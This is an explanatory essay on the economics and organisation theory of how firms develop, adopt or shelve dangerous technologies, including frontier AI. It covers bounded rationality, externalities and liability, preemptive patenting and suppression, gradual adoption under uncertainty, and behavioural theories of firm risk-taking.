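# Limited information, competition and liability: when firms develop, adopt or suppress dangerous technologies

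## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies sometimes control a technology that could earn them a great deal of money but could also do very large harm, much of it to people who never bought the product or agreed to the risk. Economists, organisation theorists and lawyers study how companies decide what to do with such technologies, and much of their recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). A company can develop the technology further, adopt it in its own business, wait, or shelve it. It has to choose without knowing how likely a disaster is, and its competitors are usually working on something similar. If a disaster happens, the law may or may not make the company pay for the harm.

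### Developing, adopting and suppressing

Developing a technology means building it or making it more powerful, and adopting it means using it to make or sell something else. Few companies develop AI on a large scale, but many adopt it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers more than 500 large American companies from 2016 to 2025, traces the technology sector's huge capital spending to fewer than six of them. Adoption is much more widespread, but uneven. 62% of technology companies had one of the top two adoption scores in 2025, while 18% of all the companies made no mention of adopting AI.

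The distinction between developing and adopting a technology matters because danger can arise at either stage. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model all of the danger as coming from development. A firm that stops improving its technology keeps earning from what it has already built and adds no further risk. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) instead studies misuse after businesses in many sectors have adopted a technology, a risk that society learns about only over time.

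Both kinds of danger appear in a single equation in the work of Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, whose subject is frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The monthly rate of catastrophe there is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

The term h is "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given capability in use for another month. The term k × speed is "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. If a developer pauses, its speed falls to zero and the step hazard disappears, but the state hazard remains and falls only as safety research accumulates. Pacing means slowing development so that safety work can keep up, without stopping for good. Racing, its opposite, means developing at full speed for fear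 that a rival will get ahead. A handful of boards make the decisions for everybody if most of the danger lies in training, but thousands of ordinary companies make them if most of it lies in use.

Suppression means keeping a workable technology off the market, so a firm that abandons a design because it does not work has not suppressed it. A company can shelve its own invention, buy someone else's to keep it unused, or agree with its rivals that all of them will hold the technology back. The law review article *Better, Faster, Cheaper* defines suppression as shelving an invention that others would like to make or use "if they knew about it". This lack of knowledge makes the practice hard to study. American judges have disagreed about whether a patent owner may leave an invention unused. One opinion quoted in the article treats non-use as any property owner's privilege, "without question of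 motive". A judge in 1886 held that the owner must either use the patent or let others use it on reasonable terms. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in a Supreme Court case of 1945, wanted to end the rule allowing non-use.

A technology that would do more harm than good should be suppressed, whatever its owner's reason for doing so. The word "suppress" is therefore not always an accusation, though it sounds like one and often is.

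### Profit maximisation and its limits

The standard account of how firms decide is that they maximise profit. In the simplest version, which Simon (1996) sets out in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, a manager knows the cost and revenue of each quantity of output and picks the quantity for which revenue exceeds cost by the most. Suppose that q units sell for 100q − q² in total and cost 20 each. Profit is then 80q − q², which is highest at 40 units, where one more unit adds as much to revenue (100 − 2q) as to cost (20). The equivalent for a risky choice is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

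Herbert Simon spent much of his career arguing that real firms cannot do this. In his 1978 Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, he pointed out that the classical model requires a decision-maker who knows every option, knows or can compute the consequences of each, is certain how to value those consequences, and can compare them all on one scale. Simon first noticed the problem in the 1930s, when he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which two city agencies ran together. The agencies' heads agreed on the programme's aims but still fought over whether to spend money on maintenance or on play supervisors. The textbook remedy was to shift money between the two until the last dollar spent on each did equal good, but they could not apply it because nobody could measure what a dollar spent on either one achieved.

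Simon used the term bounded rationality for choice with limited information, time and ability to calculate, where the option chosen need not be the best one available. He thought people actually satisfice, which means they search until they find an option that meets their aspiration level, the threshold for good enough, and then stop. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of a person selling a house, who receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The best possible rule is to hold out each day for the price the seller could expect to get, on average, by waiting, but calculating that price requires the probability of every offer on every later day. A seller without those probabilities starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until someone meets it. Aspirations rise when good options are easy to find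 and fall when they are not.

Milton Friedman, the best-known defender of the older view, thought the gap between best and good enough was too small to matter, provided that the theory predicts well. Other economists have added an evolutionary argument: competition drives out firms that earn less than they could, so the survivors behave as if they had calculated how to maximize profit. Simon replied that the facts offered as support don't show which theory is right. For instance, people buy less of something when its price rises, but they would do so under a wide range of decision rules, some of them irrational. He also thought the classical theory was weakest under uncertainty and imperfect competition, the conditions facing a company with a dangerous technology and two or three rivals. The evolutionary argument is particularly weak when disasters are rare. A firm that takes a 1% chance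 of ruin will come out ahead of its cautious competitor 99 times in 100, and the market will then reward it as if it had been better managed.

Satisficing has a cost of its own as a theory. An economist who assumes maximisation can predict a firm's choice from its circumstances alone. To predict what a satisficer will do, one must also know its aspiration level and the order in which it happens to look at its options, and Simon conceded that he had no theory of that order. (How organisations search, and what they learn from the results, is a subject in itself.)

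### Harm that falls on others

Even a firm that calculates perfectly can make a choice that is bad for everyone else, because some of the costs and benefits of its decision fall on other people. Economists call these effects externalities. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, describes the result as prices that do not fully capture costs.

A company that owns 200 units, for example, might consider a project that would earn it 10 but has a 1% chance of harming other people by 5,000. If the harm occurs, a court can take no more than the 200 the company owns, so its expected loss is at most 1% of 200, or 2. The company therefore expects to gain at least 8, and it proceeds. The expected harm to other people is 1% of 5,000, or 50, so after counting the company's earnings of 10, society is worse off by 40 on average.

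This example doesn't depend on unusual greed or a mistake. The company would have to own more than 1,000 before the threat of losing it all outweighed the 10. The figure of 2 is a high estimate, since it is based on the victims being able to prove who harmed them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

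A shared hazard is a risk of disaster that one firm's action creates for its rivals as well as itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), every firm is exposed as soon as the most advanced firm's capabilities exceed the available safety measures, however careful the others have been. Each developer gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Gan calls the resulting distortion the hazard externality.

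Suppose the same disaster would also ruin two competitors that own 200 each, and that their 400 is part of the 5,000. The company's own expected loss is still 2, but a single owner of all three firms would count a loss of 6. So would the three firms if they could bind themselves to a common rule, which is why competitors might all want to slow down together even though none wants to do it alone. But the three firms would still approve the project together, because most of the harm falls outside the industry and their joint expected loss of 6 is less than the gain of 10. Gan acknowledges that his own benchmark has the same limitation, since a rule that is best for the developers jointly leaves out what other people stand to lose.

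Some AI executives describe their situation in roughly these terms. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement very hard to reach.

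### Two opposite errors

A company can develop or adopt a dangerous technology too quickly, or it can hold back a useful one. Either error can come from sound calculation or from poor information, and the remedy depends on the cause.

The company that owns 200 moves too fast even though it calculates its expected loss correctly. A company that owns 5,000 could pay for all the harm, but if its managers believe the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100, they expect to lose only 0.5 and also go ahead. Making the first company liable for more of the damage would change its decision, but the second is already liable for all of it and needs a better estimate of the risk.

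Firms can also hold back a technology for calculated reasons. AT&T, the American telephone company, paid for a world-class laboratory and then delayed using useful inventions from it. *The Profitable Suppression of Inventions* offers an explanation of how such a delay can be profitable. By staying with the old technology, which a newcomer would also have to use, an established firm can expose the newcomer to more risk and so deter it from entering the market.

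Poor information can produce the same result. Suppose the harm in the example is 500 instead of 5,000. The expected harm is then 5, and the project would leave society better off by 5. Managers who had no idea of the odds might follow one of the classical rules Simon lists and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They would refuse the project because they could lose everything. Simon tried a problem of this type on students and friends, in a test he called crude. They disliked any option that offered "very large profit or ruin" at unknown odds, and tried to invent a safer one that the problem did not allow.

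Better evidence does not guarantee better estimates. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* describes laboratory experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people ignored both how reliable new evidence was and what they already had reason to believe. It also describes experiments, reviewed by Ward Edwards, in which people changed their estimates much less than the evidence warranted. After a run of safe years or one alarming test, a company could therefore change its estimate of the risk of a rare disaster too much or too little.

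Some real cases are hard to classify. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. The companies may have weighed the new risk correctly or just reacted out of fear, and the size of the fall is consistent with both.

Slow adoption is not necessarily a mistake either. Acemoglu and Lensman find that gradual adoption is best for society because it gives people time to learn about the risks. When the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. Governments face a similar difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Governments also have less information than AI developers, who know what went wrong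 in training and how their models performed on internal tests but leave much of this unpublished.

### Kinds of evidence

Economic models are useful for working out what follows from a set of incentives and which assumption a result depends on, but they are poor at estimating magnitudes. In Gan's main case, three racing developers get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would extend it to 69 months. Gan states explicitly that such numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. He set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose the research effort he had assumed. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of competition would lead them to choose that effort.

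Theories of organisations start from watching people decide, so they are closer to how decisions are really made. Simon complained that such fieldwork is slow and expensive, and that companies seldom let researchers near the decisions that matter. Laboratory experiments don't need that access and can isolate a single cause. In one experiment, people guessed the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% one letter. Most looked for patterns and got 58% right, but they would have got 70% right by always naming the common letter. Simon expected at least as much variety in real decisions as in a task this simple, and a laboratory result is a weak guide to how a board of directors will depart from the best choice.

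Surveys and statistics are the only way to learn how common something is. They are less useful for identifying motives, because the same totals often fit both a maximising firm and a satisficing one. Case histories can reveal motives if the documents survive, and they prove that something can happen, but they don't show how often it does. Case histories of suppression also overrepresent failed attempts, because an invention that a company successfully suppressed leaves little evidence for historians to find.

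The recorded conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence on AI, the technology that now worries people most, but the record is short and the companies write much of it themselves. Their actions deserve more weight than their promises, because a study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that the industry's earlier voluntary commitments were fulfilled unevenly. Statutes and court decisions determine how much of the 200 is at stake. For AI, this remains unsettled because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and because responsibility is spread among the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, and the person who used it.

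## Economic models of one firm: when launching pays and when shelving pays

A firm that already sells a profitable product has less to gain from a better one than a newcomer would. Suppose the old product will earn 60, the new one would earn 80 in its place, and launching it costs 25. A newcomer with the market to itself would make 80 − 25 = 55. The established firm would also make 55 by launching, but it would make 60 by keeping the old product, so it would make 5 more by shelving the new one.

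### The replacement effect

The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this effect in inventions that cut production costs. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), he compared a monopolist with an inventor who licenses the same idea to a competitive industry. The firm in the earlier example earns 100q − q² in revenue from q units. It makes 40 units at a cost of 20 each, for a profit of 1,600. An invention that lowers its unit cost to 19 adds about 40 to that profit. Competing firms would have sold 80 units at a price of 20, and an inventor could charge them 1 per unit for the same invention and collect 80.

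Arrow proved that an inventor who sells to a competitive industry always gains more from a cost-saving invention than a monopolist does. The difference grows with the cost saving, up to a maximum equal to the monopolist's existing profit. The opening example is at that maximum. The newcomer gains 55 and the established firm loses 5, so the difference is 60, which is what the old product earns. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the new product replaces profits that the established firm already earns.

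Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. If newcomers could displace a firm with their own inventions, he considered its situation closer to competition than to monopoly. His ranking can also reverse when the invention is a new product rather than a cheaper process. In the model of *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist selling both the old and the new product gains more from innovating than a newcomer competing against the old product, but only if the new product is of higher quality. The monopolist gains more because it can set the two prices together, while two competitors would undercut each other.

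### Paying to keep a rival out

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to Arrow that an established firm (the "incumbent") behaves differently when someone else might launch the product. Gilbert gave a numerical version of the argument in a chapter of *Strategy, Predation, and Antitrust Analysis*, edited by Salop (1981). If a newcomer in the opening example also launched the product, at a cost of 25, it would earn 30, and competition would cut the incumbent's earnings from 60 to 25.

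| Outcome | Incumbent's profit | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches | 60 | 0 |
| Incumbent launches | 55 | 0 |
| Newcomer launches | 25 | 5 |

If the technology is for sale, the newcomer will pay at most 5 for it. The incumbent will pay up to 35 to prevent the newcomer's entry, which would cut its profit from 60 to 25, so it wins the bidding. Ignoring the purchase price, the incumbent would then make 55 by launching the product and 60 by shelving it, so it shelves it because of the replacement effect. If launching cost only 15, the incumbent would still buy the technology, but it would launch the product and make 65.

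The incumbent will outbid a newcomer whenever its profit as a monopolist exceeds the two firms' combined profit if they competed. Gilbert considered it reasonable to presume that this condition holds in most circumstances, since competition usually lowers an industry's total profit. His example of a "sleeping patent", one that its owner never uses, has two practically identical products. A monopolist earns 100 with either or both, but two competitors would earn 40 each. The monopolist can spend just over 40 on patenting the second product and protect 60 of profit without ever making that product. It would have no reason to spend the money without the threat of entry.

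The incumbent may win the patent even if it is worse at research. In another of Gilbert's examples, a patent is worth 70 to a newcomer and 80 to the monopolist. The monopolist would therefore spend 79 to develop something the newcomer could have developed for 70.

None of these figures includes harm to outsiders. The incumbent in the table will pay up to 35 to shelve the newcomer's product, whether it would have injured thousands of people or cured them. If the product is dangerous, shelving it is good for society, but only by luck. Legal liability can also stop the newcomer from launching if it expects to pay more than 5 in damages, and the incumbent would then keep its 60 without buying anything.

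### Why incumbents do not always succeed

Gilbert admitted that his argument, taken alone, predicts more of this behaviour than anyone observes. His main explanation was that most products can be designed in many ways. A competitor can make a good toaster, for example, without infringing anyone's patents. The incumbent in the table could buy six equivalent designs at slightly more than 5 each, but seven would cost more than the 35 it is protecting. Buying and shelving is therefore a realistic strategy mainly where there are very few ways to build a competing product.

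An inventor can also make the purchase harder. *Bargaining in Patent Licensing with Inefficient Outcomes* (Tauman, Weiss and Zhao, 2017) studies an outside inventor whose technology is useless to a monopolist but would let new firms enter its market. The inventor may license a few entrants before approaching the monopolist, even though this reduces the total profit available to share. In an example with linear demand, an inventor who has sold no licences would sell two if the talks failed. An inventor who has already sold one would sell three more, so the monopolist would face four competitors instead of two and has more reason to pay. Once any entrant has a licence, the technology is in use and the monopolist can no longer shelve it. The paper gives a loose parallel from single-serve coffee. Keurig sold four licences for its coffee capsules before Green Mountain Coffee Roasters finished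 buying the company, and Green Mountain later bought all four licensees as well.

Other economists questioned whether the incumbent would win the patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the argument depends on the winner being unable to sell the patent. If the winner can sell it, newcomers who are better at research always win the race. The incumbent could then buy the patent from them, so Salant's point affects who does the inventing more than who ends up owning the result. Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, showed that when the outcome of research is uncertain, the incumbent can win less than half the time. An incumbent keeps earning its old profit until the race ends, so it has less reason to hurry.

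These models show that a well-informed firm can profit from buying a useful technology and shelving it. Finding out how often firms do so requires data, including data on acquisitions that end a competing project.

### Adoption when nobody knows the damage

In the models so far, everyone knows what the technology will do. Uncertainty about its damage gives society, as well as a monopolist, a further reason to hold back.

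Suppose that a technology would bring society 10 in each of two years, but has a 25% chance of also doing 30 of damage in each year. On average it is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 a year, so adopting it now is worth 5 over both years, ignoring interest. Adoption is irreversible, but a year of research would show whether the technology is safe. If society waits, it gains nothing in the first year and adopts the technology in the second only if it is safe, which is worth 75% of 10, or 7.5. Waiting is better by 2.5, even for someone who does not mind risk. This is the option value of waiting, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

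Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman build this idea into a model of a whole economy with many sectors in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become by then, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old one.

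People in this model learn from each year that passes without a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant average rate, so each quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming at all. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assume that, if it is, it would take 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes's rule, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40.

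A sector should switch when the extra output it would get now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)].

N is a sector's yearly output with the new technology, which grows at rate G, and O is its yearly output with the old technology, which grows at rate g. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly rate of arrival, and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is society's discount rate. The product μλη is the chance per year of a disaster that traps the sector. The square brackets contain the present value of the loss from being trapped, which is the old output that the sector gives up for good plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new output.

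The best path is gradual because this condition holds at different times in different sectors. At the start, μ is high and the new technology is hardly better than the old one, so no sector should switch. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the gap in output widens, and the sectors with the least potential damage switch first. If every sector switched at the start, a disaster would trap a large share of them in the new technology.

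Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which the old technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. The table applies their condition to these numbers, with the new technology growing by either 2.6% or 3.8% a year.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
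|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology is ahead at 20 years but well behind at 30 and 40. A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. Its damage grows along with its power, so a sector that gets stuck with it suffers much more harm. Damage that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% annually has a present value of about 71, compared with 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Waiting a few years also gives up only a small part of the total benefit when most of that benefit lies in the distant future.

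This result depends heavily on the assumption that damage grows with the technology's power. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman rerun the example with damage of a fixed size, and the conclusion reverses. Faster growth then calls for faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. They argue that many of the feared harms of AI grow with its capabilities. That seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation, but it's less obvious for harms such as students no longer learning because a machine does their homework.

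The case for starting slowly and then accelerating is also less general than the case for gradual adoption, because it depends on sectors differing in how much damage they could suffer. If they differ instead in how much they would gain, learning tends to make adoption fast early on and slower later. The timescale of 40 to 60 years is an illustration. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% figure by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser misuses.

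### Why firms adopt too fast and one tax is not enough

A private firm in this model uses the same condition as society, but with a smaller number for damage, because it keeps all of the extra output and bears only part of the harm. Suppose a sector's potential damage is 4 times its output and the firm would bear half of it. With the slower-growing technology, society would want the sector to switch after about 40 years, but the firm would switch after about 29.

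A tax on using the technology can correct this if it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. The right tax is highest in sectors where switching back is hardest and where the damage to society most exceeds the damage to the firm. It also changes over time and eventually falls to zero if people learn about the risk faster than the technology grows.

A uniform tax on all sectors can slow adoption, but it cannot change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms. Suppose AI could do 5 units of damage through social media, of which the platforms would bear 1, and 2 units in factories, of which the owners would bear 1.5. Society would want the factories to adopt first. A uniform tax costs both sectors the same, so the platforms, which have less to lose, still adopt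 before the factories. Such a tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors where AI could do the most damage to society are also those where firms would bear the most damage themselves.

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox" for the other cases, in which sectors with low potential damage may adopt the technology freely and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation when firms bear only part of the damage, and combining it with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone. The regulator needs less information than it would to set a separate tax for every sector, but it still has to know which sectors are dangerous.

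### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns just as quickly when nobody uses the technology as when everybody does. They say they assume this mostly for simplicity. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls it "lab learning" and argues that the case for delay depends on it. If people can discover harms only by using a technology, they learn nothing by waiting.

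The technology in the earlier example brings 10 a year and has a 25% chance of doing damage of 30. In this version, only use reveals the damage, but society can drop the technology as soon as it does. Adopting at once brings 2.5 on average in the first year. By the second year everyone knows whether to continue, so that year brings an expected 7.5, for a total of 10. Waiting brings only 2.5, because the second year begins with the same ignorance as the first. A trial would be worthwhile even if the chance of damage were 35%. The technology would then lose 0.5 on average in the first year, but the second year would bring an expected 6.5.

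The answer is less one-sided when adoption is irreversible. In Gans's model, wider use makes any harm more likely to be discovered, so a partial rollout gives partial information. Suppose the chance of damage is 35%. Adopting everywhere at once loses 1 on average over the two years, never adopting gains nothing, and adopting in half the economy first gains 1. That half rollout has a 50% chance of revealing the damage if it exists. If the chance of damage is 25%, the best first step is to adopt in three quarters of the economy. The chance to learn through use therefore makes someone who thinks damage is unlikely more cautious, and it can also make someone who thinks damage is likely more willing to adopt.

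So the disagreement is largely about whether tests can find the harm before release. Gans accepts that they often can for drugs, medical treatments and buildings. He doubts it for technologies whose effects depend on how people respond, such as a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial but changes behaviour once millions of people use it. History gives him some support. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) cites Thomas Midgley, who invented both freon for refrigerators and anti-knock petrol. Governments later judged that the damage to the ozone layer and the lead pollution outweighed the benefits, and pushed industry towards costlier substitutes. But Gans also describes technologies that were much harder to leave, such as petrol cars, whose pollution was known for decades before drivers began to switch to electric ones in significant numbers.

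Gans's argument works best for harms that arrive in small amounts and that society can stop. He wrote mainly about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and set these apart from catastrophic risks. If the first sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself, the potential harm from a trial may outweigh the value of the information. His argument also doesn't show that firms left alone will run the right trials. A firm that adopts early bears the cost of an experiment that all its competitors learn from, and it may ignore damage to anyone else.

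In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that when the leading technology may be harmful, it can be better to put more research into it than to fund alternatives as a precaution, because enough research can raise its benefits above even the harm it might do. In his main model, however, the harm stays the same size as the technology improves. If the harm grew in proportion to the benefits, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, more research would not raise the benefits above the harm.

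### What the firm has to know

All these models assume well-informed decision-makers. Arrow's monopolist knows its costs and demand before and after the invention. The incumbent that buys and shelves a technology knows what a newcomer would earn and how far its own profit would fall. Acemoglu and Lensman's firms do not know whether a disaster is coming, but they know the odds, how quickly it would arrive and how much they would lose, and they update their beliefs correctly each year. Gans says he leaves bounded rationality aside.

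An incumbent that would gain from buying and shelving a technology may fail to do so if it misjudges its rivals. Suppose its managers wrongly think the newcomer would reduce their profit of 60 by only 3. They will then bid no more than 3 for the technology, the newcomer will get it for slightly more, and the incumbent's profit will fall to 25. Gilbert describes a similar error, in which a monopolist spends enough to deter rivals with modest expectations but not those with high ones. Tauman and colleagues point out that an incumbent may also not know that a competing technology exists.

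Uncertainty about a rival can also make a firm act too soon. In *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, Hsu and Lambrecht model an incumbent that does not know how much its challenger would have to invest. Even a small chance that the challenger will invest first gives the incumbent a reason to invest as soon as it can break even. The incumbent then loses most of the value of waiting, even though the challenger may not have been in a position to invest.

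Mistakes about the danger matter more because making a firm pay for all the harm does not correct them, as with the earlier company that owned 5,000. If a firm would bear all the damage its sector could suffer, equal to twice its output, and starts from the correct 20% chance of disaster, it should adopt the slower-growing technology after about 29 years. If its managers put the chance at 2%, they will adopt it after about 7 years. The tax on ignored damage would be zero for this firm, but a rule that made it wait would still work.

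A firm can also draw too much comfort from the absence of accidents. Suppose managers initially see a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. They believe it would take 5 years on average to arrive, when it would actually take 20. After 10 years without a disaster, they will have lowered their estimate to about 3%, when the evidence justifies lowering it only to about 13%.

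## Theories of how organisations decide with limited information

In a large company, nobody can keep a single estimate of the risk and update it correctly every year. The sales staff want the product out sooner, the engineers want more time for tests, and neither group sees all the evidence. Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, started from this observation in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963).

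### Conflicting goals, targets and search

Cyert and March describe a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and never fully settle their differences. The firm limits conflict by giving each department its own target and dealing with conflicting goals one at a time. A company may rush a launch in spring because it is behind schedule, then tighten its safety checks in autumn because a test went badly, without anyone deciding how much added safety would justify a month's delay.

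In Cyert and March's formula, a firm's new target, or aspiration level, is a weighted average of its old one, its own latest result and the latest results of comparable firms. Suppose a firm was aiming for a 10% return but earned 6%, while its competitors earned 12%. With weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter, it will aim for 9.5% next. If its competitors had earned 20%, it would aim for 11.5%, even though its own return was the same.

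When a result falls below the aspiration level, managers start looking for a remedy, which Cyert and March call "problemistic search". They look first near the symptom and what the firm already does, and they stop once the result recovers. A hazard that has not yet caused a missed target does not trigger this search.

Managers can consider their firm's performance low even when it leads its industry. Greve (2003), in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback*, recounts that General Motors' share of the American car market fell from 49% in 1980 to below 40% in 1987. It was still the world's largest carmaker, but its managers were used to doing better. They formed a manufacturing venture with Toyota, bought stakes in Asian carmakers and created a new brand, Saturn, while continuing a factory investment programme that eventually cost $40 billion.

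For routine decisions, firms avoid forecasting and follow rules of thumb. Cyert and March studied a department store whose buyers set prices by dividing the cost by 0.6 and moving the result to the nearest 95 cents, so that an item costing $9 would sell for $14.95. Their simulation of the store's rules, which did not assume profit maximisation, predicted 188 of 197 ordinary prices to the cent. But a store sets thousands of prices and soon learns which ones are wrong. A company launches a potentially disastrous technology only once or a few times, so it has far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

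### Routines and selection

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter extended these ideas from single firms to whole industries in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that most of a firm's knowledge lies in its routines, the regular ways its people produce, hire, test and invest. Routines also work as a truce between departments, so changing one can reopen an old conflict. Firms with profitable routines grow, while others shrink or copy those routines, and the industry changes even if nobody in it has worked out the best policy.

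This kind of selection favours firms that grow quickly, whether or not they are prudent. Suppose an industry starts with 100 cautious firms and 100 bold ones, all the same size. The cautious firms grow by 5% a year. The bold ones grow by 8%, but each has a 1% chance every year of a disaster that destroys it. After 20 years, about 82 bold firms are left, and on average they make up 59% of the industry. Harm to outsiders doesn't affect this result. If one firm's disaster also destroyed all its competitors, selection could not favour caution, because the cautious firms would disappear along with the bold ones.

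Selection can also favour firms that are slow to adjust their aspiration levels. Greve (2002), in *Sticky Aspirations*, simulated firms that adjusted at different speeds. Slow adjusters performed better and took over the population, sooner when selection was stronger. Consistent with this, data on format changes at radio stations showed slower adjustment in more competitive markets. A slow adjuster does not lower its aspirations after one bad year, so it may stay dissatisfied and keep searching for longer than its results seem to justify.

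### Why firms take risks they do not see

If each firm has a 1% risk of a disaster each year, about 82% of firms will go 20 years without one (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82), so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A firm that initially thinks its yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 45% after 20 years without a disaster. Managers who go only by experience will still conclude that the danger is negligible.

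Pooling firms' records makes it much easier to tell a high risk from a low one. A hundred firms observed for 20 years would have about 20 disasters between them if each firm's annual risk were 1%, and about 2 if it were 0.1%. A new technology has no such pool, and near misses are a poor substitute because people can interpret them as signs of either danger or safety. March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz pointed out in 1991 that when a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, this is evidence both that collisions are a threat and that pilots can avoid them.

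Managers may not use probability estimates even when they have them. March and Zur Shapira concluded in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) that executives are rather insensitive to such estimates and pay more attention to critical performance targets. They also found that executives distinguish sharply between gambling and taking risks, and regard only taking risks as part of their job.

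A target can make a poor gamble attractive. Suppose a firm needs to earn 10 to meet its aspiration level. A safe plan would earn 7, and a risky plan has a 40% chance of earning 12 and a 60% chance of earning 2, for an average of 6. A manager who wants the highest expected profit chooses the safe plan, but one who cares about reaching 10 chooses the risky plan, because only the risky plan can earn that much. If the firm would go bankrupt if it earned less than 3, however, a manager worried about survival chooses the safe plan. March and Shapira thought that managers shift their attention between these two reference points, the aspiration level and the survival point.

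In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) tested whether small and large firms respond differently to poor results, using data on 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995. They predicted that small firms, being closer to failure, would become more cautious and that large firms would take more risk. They measured risk-taking by factory expansion, which was hard to reverse because shipyard machinery is specialised and the firms guaranteed lifetime employment. Small firms below their aspiration level did take less risk as performance fell. Large firms took more risk on some measures and showed no change on others.

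A rich company that has fallen behind should therefore be more likely to take risks than a poor one. This prediction is relevant to laboratory work on laggards in technological races. However, the shipbuilders were risking their own money. A firm that could survive a disaster because other people would bear most of the damage has little reason to think about its survival point. Greve also found that falling performance barely raises the rate at which organisations change, whereas an equal improvement lowers it considerably, so firms may more often become complacent after success than desperate after failure.

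Forecasting introduces another bias. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people take an "inside view", predicting a project's outcome from its own plan and neglecting how similar projects turned out. Kahneman had once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, who had just given an estimate in that range, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team took eight years. Engineers who have planned a safeguard can make the same mistake, because picturing the plan working is easier than finding out how often such safeguards have failed.

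### Why firms neglect technologies that would pay

Kahneman and Lovallo argue that the same habit of treating each decision as unique can make firms too cautious. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain 200 or lose 100. A manager who looks at it alone sees a 50% chance of a loss. Over ten such independent projects, the chance of losing money is 17%, so a company with many of them should accept them all. This reasoning works only for losses that the company can survive. A project with a 1% chance of ruining the company looks almost safe on its own, but 20 such projects bring the chance of ruin to 18%.

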